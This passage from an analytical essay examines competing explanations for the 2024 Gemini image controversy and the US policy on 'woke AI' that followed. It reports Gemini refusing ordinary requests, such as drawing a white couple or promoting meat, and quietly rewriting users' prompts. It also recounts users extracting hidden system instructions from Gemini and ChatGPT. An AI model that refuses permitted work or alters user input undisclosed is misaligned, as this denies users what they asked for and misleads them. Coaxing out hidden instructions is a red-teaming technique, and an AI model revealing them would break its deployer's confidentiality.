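Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, began with an explanation close to Mitchell's. He accused Google of timidity and thought it had trained its models too aggressively because it feared bad press. He changed his mind within a week, after users posted Gemini's text answers. Gemini refused to help promote meat and answered that it was hard to say whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had caused more harm. Thompson thought a timid company would not express such opinions so openly.

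Thompson now blamed Google's culture. He argued that dominance in search had sheltered Google as dominance in personal computers had sheltered Microsoft, whose employees once held a mock funeral for the iPhone. He also argued that some at Google had come to think they had an obligation to tell users what to believe. He wanted the company to remove employees who were using it to pursue a political program, and the managers who had let them, up to and including Pichai.

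Thompson also quoted the election forecaster Nate Silver, who wrote that asking for pictures of Vikings or hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case". Silver therefore considered the results predictable and was puzzled by how Google had approved them. Mitchell agreed that such requests were foreseeable. She inferred that the people best able to foresee them had no say, whereas Silver thought Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed".

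*Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), published in The Free Press, bases its case on interviews with several former Google employees. Shaun Maguire, who was a partner at Google Ventures (Google's investment arm) from 2016 to 2019, said Gemini's pictures had not shocked him at all. Others described pressure not to hire white men, and said engineers had to list the "DEI impact" (diversity, equity and inclusion) of even tiny software fixes. Google Ventures called Maguire's claims baseless.

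Mitchell had worked at the same company and drew the opposite lesson. She ended her Time essay by looking forward to technology executives "as diverse as the images Gemini generates".

The former employees mostly described hiring and office life, and Maguire had left more than four years before the launch. Their accounts make it plausible that a plan to add variety to pictures met little resistance inside Google, but they don't explain why the plan applied to pictures of German soldiers.

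Other companies' products made similar mistakes, which weakens an explanation based on Google alone. Meta's image generator, Imagine, also drew Black founding fathers, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*. Albergotti (2024), in *Google’s AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma*, found that OpenAI's DALL·E refused to draw "a beautiful white model" but accepted the same request for a Black model, though the women it drew were not Black. Critics could reply that these companies share a culture. If so, replacing Google's management would not be enough to fix the problem.

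### The case for haste

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson argued that Google's AI was too rushed rather than too woke. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told The Guardian that Google seemed to have released Gemini before fully testing it because of the company's rivalry with OpenAI. Othman Laraki, a former Google product manager whom Albergotti quoted, thought Google had moved too slowly for a decade and was now trying to innovate in a panic.

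Haste can explain why Google did not catch the fault, but not why the fault existed. A company that was only rushing would probably make many kinds of errors, whereas the errors in the pictures that caused the scandal were mostly in one direction, and Google had deliberately built something to push the pictures that way. Mitchell's account explains both the fault and the failure to catch it, since she thought that Google had a reasonable aim but applied it without thinking enough about how people would use the system.

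### How Gemini changed the prompts

In February 2024 an X user, Conor Grogan, got Gemini to print what looked like hidden instructions to specify different genders and ethnicities whenever the user had not, so that all groups would be equally represented. Under such a rule, Gemini would have to vary the race of "a German soldier from 1943", because the request does not mention race.

Gemini may have invented the text, since a language model asked for its instructions can produce plausible ones even if it has none. But OpenAI seems to have used a similar rule. Albergotti reported that Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis tricked ChatGPT into revealing an instruction to "use all different descents with equal probability". Even so, DALL·E drew five white men when Albergotti asked for a group of orthopedic surgeons, so a written rule may have little effect if the system follows it loosely.

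The most detailed description came from Mike Solana, who runs the publication Pirate Wires. Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, used anonymous sources close to the project to describe roughly these steps:

1. Gemini recognizes that the user wants a picture and sends the request to a smaller language model.
2. The smaller model rewrites the request to add variety. "Show me an auto mechanic" becomes a request for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman with a wrench, a Native American mechanic in a hard hat, and so on.
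3. The image model checks the new prompts against rules on subjects such as self-harm, children and real people.
4. It draws the pictures, checks them against the same rules and returns them.

Google had trained the smaller model on examples written by a third language model, which worked from a diversity "preamble" several pages long. It used an efficient training method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. If one layer of a model contains a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, ordinary training may adjust all one million. LoRA can instead train two thin grids, one of 1,000 by 8 and the other of 8 by 1,000, which together contain only 16,000 numbers, and add their product to the original grid.

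If Solana's sources were right, the rewriting model had learned its rule from examples. A model trained mostly on requests like the one for a mechanic could easily learn to add variety to any request for a person. In that case, Google could not have fixed the problem by deleting a sentence from the model's instructions, though it could have bypassed the model. This would fit Raghavan's statement that Google's "tuning" had failed to account for some cases.

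Solana is openly hostile to Google's diversity programs, and readers cannot check his anonymous sources. But his main point has support. According to Albergotti, Bloomberg also reported that Google had modified users' prompts without their knowledge. Grogan's text and Solana's description differ on whether the rule was in Gemini's own instructions or in a separate model, but Google could have used both.

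In all three accounts, the prompt was changed before it reached the image model, as in Mitchell's example of the Indigenous chef. None supports her other suggestion, re-ranking. Solana describes a system that checks finished pictures for forbidden content but does not sort them by skin tone. His account also doesn't explain the refusals, because none of the rules he lists would block a picture of a white couple.

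### What did Google know before launch?

Google openly said it had meant to show a range of people, and there is no evidence that anyone there wanted Black German soldiers. The dispute is over whether Google knew its correction would spoil historical pictures and launched the feature anyway.

Google's leaders described the failure as an accident. "This wasn't what we intended", Raghavan wrote in Google's post. Brin said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). Pichai promised staff better evaluations and launch processes.

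Solana's sources said that someone had warned the team about "overdiversification" before launch, and that the team understood that the system worsened the results of even harmless requests. If the sources were right, Brin's explanation is at best incomplete, because Google already knew about the problem.

Such a warning would not mean the team intended to produce the soldiers, because a team can know about a fault and underestimate how often it will appear or how angry people will be. The warning would also fit part of Mitchell's account, since somebody foresaw trouble and could not prevent it. But Solana does not identify who gave the warning, and it may have come from engineers rather than the specialists Mitchell had in mind.

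The refusals are harder to attribute to a lack of expertise. Gemini drew a Chinese couple but refused to draw a white one, though the request was just as clear. Experts can help a company honor clear requests only if it wants to. One can therefore reasonably accept Mitchell's explanation of the soldiers and still doubt that it covers the refusals.

Raghavan wrote that Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group". The refusals could have been accidental. If a company trains an AI to reject racist requests, and many of the training examples mention white people, the AI may learn to associate the word "white" with racist requests. DALL·E's refusal to draw a white model would fit that explanation, but Google has not published anything to confirm it. Solana's sources also said the team was more embarrassed by the Black and Asian Nazis than by the missing white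 people.

### Did the ethics experts lack power?

Solana's report most weakens Mitchell's case on how much power ethics staff had. His sources said that Google's Responsible AI team, which works on reducing the harms of AI systems, "really championed" the design. One person close to the project estimated that "probably half of our engineering hours" went into adding diversity. If these accounts are accurate, ethics staff had a great deal of influence over this feature.

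Mitchell could answer that they were the wrong people. According to Techstrong AI's summary of her thread on X, she called for ethics or responsible AI work based on expertise rather than public relations concerns. A team that worked mainly to avoid another gorilla incident might have had plenty of power but little of the expertise she meant.

That answer could be right, but it could also protect her from any evidence. If every ethics team that fails turns out to have been doing public relations, no failure can ever count against AI ethics. The distinction is useful only if one can apply it without knowing how the product turned out. Mitchell's own writing suggests four questions:

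- Did the team include specialists in human-computer interaction, social science or cognitive science?
- Did it write down who would use the feature, and for what, before designing the correction?
- Did it test historical prompts?
- Could it delay the launch?

If Google's records showed that the answer to all four questions was yes, Mitchell's guess would be wrong, and the kind of ethics work she recommends would have produced the images of soldiers. If the team consisted of engineers working from a list of past scandals, her guess would probably be right. The public does not have the records needed to test it.

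A reorganization at Google offers her limited support. The company also had a Responsible Innovation team, separate from Responsible AI, which reviewed projects against Google's published AI principles. On February 1, 2024, the day Gemini's image feature launched, Chen (2024) reported in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* that Google was moving 90 percent of that team into its trust and safety department. The team's founder, Jen Gennai, had left. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, employees questioned whether Google could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly. This fits Mitchell's description of ethics staff losing influence. But the change came too late to have much effect on a feature that launched the same day, and the staff may have kept their influence in the new department.

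Solana thought ideology was a symptom of a larger problem, which was that "nobody's in charge". Thousands of people worked on separate pieces of Gemini and rarely worked together, and offers of help from other teams were lost or ignored. The trust and safety staff working on image generation did not build on policies that the search team had developed over many years. This part of his report is closer to Mitchell's view than to Thompson's because it suggests that Google had relevant knowledge and failed to use it, though Solana blamed weak leadership and Mitchell blamed the low standing of certain kinds of experts.

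### The text answers

Mitchell's account is weakest on Gemini's written answers. When a user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini replied that it was difficult to say, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Block and Reingold described a more telling pair of answers, in which Gemini said that whether Hitler or Elon Musk was more dangerous was a complex question, but called the same comparison between Hitler and Obama inappropriate and misleading.

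Pairs like this are better evidence of bias than single answers. A model that refuses or hedges on every comparison with Hitler may be irritating, but it treats both sides alike. Gemini treated similar questions differently depending on whom they were about. Adding ethnic terms to image prompts or re-ranking pictures can't cause that.

Mitchell could also argue that Google should have planned for political questions, an obvious use of a chatbot, but poor planning would not explain why the errors leaned in the same political direction. Silver thought they matched "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors".

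Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Brin admitted Google did not know why Gemini "leans left in many cases" and said this was not intentional. Brin added that ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company, also give answers that feel far left if tested deeply enough. If he is right about Grok, the shared cause might be web data or common training methods rather than the politics of Google's staff. But Brin gave no test results, and he had an interest in showing that other companies had the same problem.

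A former Google AI researcher told Block and Reingold that a model is "just a reflection of the people who trained it". Staff can plausibly influence a model, because companies have people reward the answers they consider good, and the views of those people, and of whoever instructs them, can affect what it writes. Data and staff could both have contributed, and screenshots are not enough to distinguish their effects. Users also posted the worst answers they found, although Silver said he had reproduced one.

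Google soon fixed the Stalin answer. Brin said Gemini was now "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered, but that figure does not cover questions the company had not thought to test.

The text answers don't refute Mitchell's explanation of the pictures, but they give the critics a reason to see the pictures as part of a pattern, and she offered no alternative explanation for that pattern. Her own language may also have made critics who blamed politics for the problem less willing to trust her remedy, because they would see politics in it too. According to Techstrong AI, she described diverse depictions in the thread as answering the question "what could the world look like with less white supremacy?"

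### The order against "woke AI"

The critics' explanation became US policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. The order describes, without naming Gemini, "one major AI model" that drew popes, American founders and Vikings as people of another race or sex because its developers had trained it to put DEI ahead of accuracy.

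The order's description is partly right. Gemini did produce such pictures, and a diversity measure was almost certainly the cause. But the order leaves out the German soldiers, one of the clearest errors, and includes the more debatable pictures of popes. It also attributes the pictures to the model's priorities, while the best evidence suggests that a separate step altered the request.

The order requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful, which includes giving priority to historical accuracy, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A hidden rule that adds ethnic terms to prompts would be hard to defend under that standard.

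Mitchell's labeled sets of pictures might comply with the order, since users would see which set was historic and the company would state its values openly. Her preference for a "dream world" default would be more contentious, because the order classifies "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI. Her proposals and the order both favor historical accuracy and disclosure, but they differ on whether showing a wider range of people is a legitimate aim.

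The rules barely reach image generators. The order defines a language model as one that produces text. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget office's instructions to agencies, Vought (2025) tells them to use the guidance for image tools "where practicable". For language models, agencies must request several documents from the seller, including "model, system, and/or data cards". Mitchell's team at Google introduced model cards, so a policy against "woke AI" now relies partly on a tool from AI ethics, the field the policy's supporters blamed. Agencies may also ask for the hidden instructions that tell a model how to respond.

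Vought's memo remains in force until December 2027 unless the budget office changes that date. Two large federal buyers have since applied the policy differently:

| Buyer | Action in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies | Mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" and a ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" from its contract clause; sellers must make "reasonable efforts" toward accurate, objective answers |
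| Pentagon | Told its buyers that compliance with the order and memo is mandatory, and gave them templates for contracts |

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that several commenters had objected to the dropped term. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the clause took effect on October 19 and that formal rulemaking will follow. The Pentagon issued its memo a day later (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). None of these rules governs the Gemini chatbot that Google offers to the public.

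Users have also accused Google's AI of other kinds of bias. Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) covered one set of complaints about Gemini in August. In October, AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, told users that Trump had won the elections of 2016 and 2024 but would not say who won in 2020, when he lost. One user asked whether Gemini was trying to win a Republican primary. Google blamed a "technology gap" and appears to have fixed the error (Bickerton, 2026, *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*). That error would be unexpected if Google had a fixed left-wing agenda, but it occurred in a different product more than two years later, so it reveals little about the Gemini of 2024.

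Mitchell does not appear to have published another account of the episode since 2024. In a later interview, she called artificial general intelligence, the idea of a system at least as capable as people, "just vibes and snake oil", according to OODA Loop's *Margaret Mitchell*.
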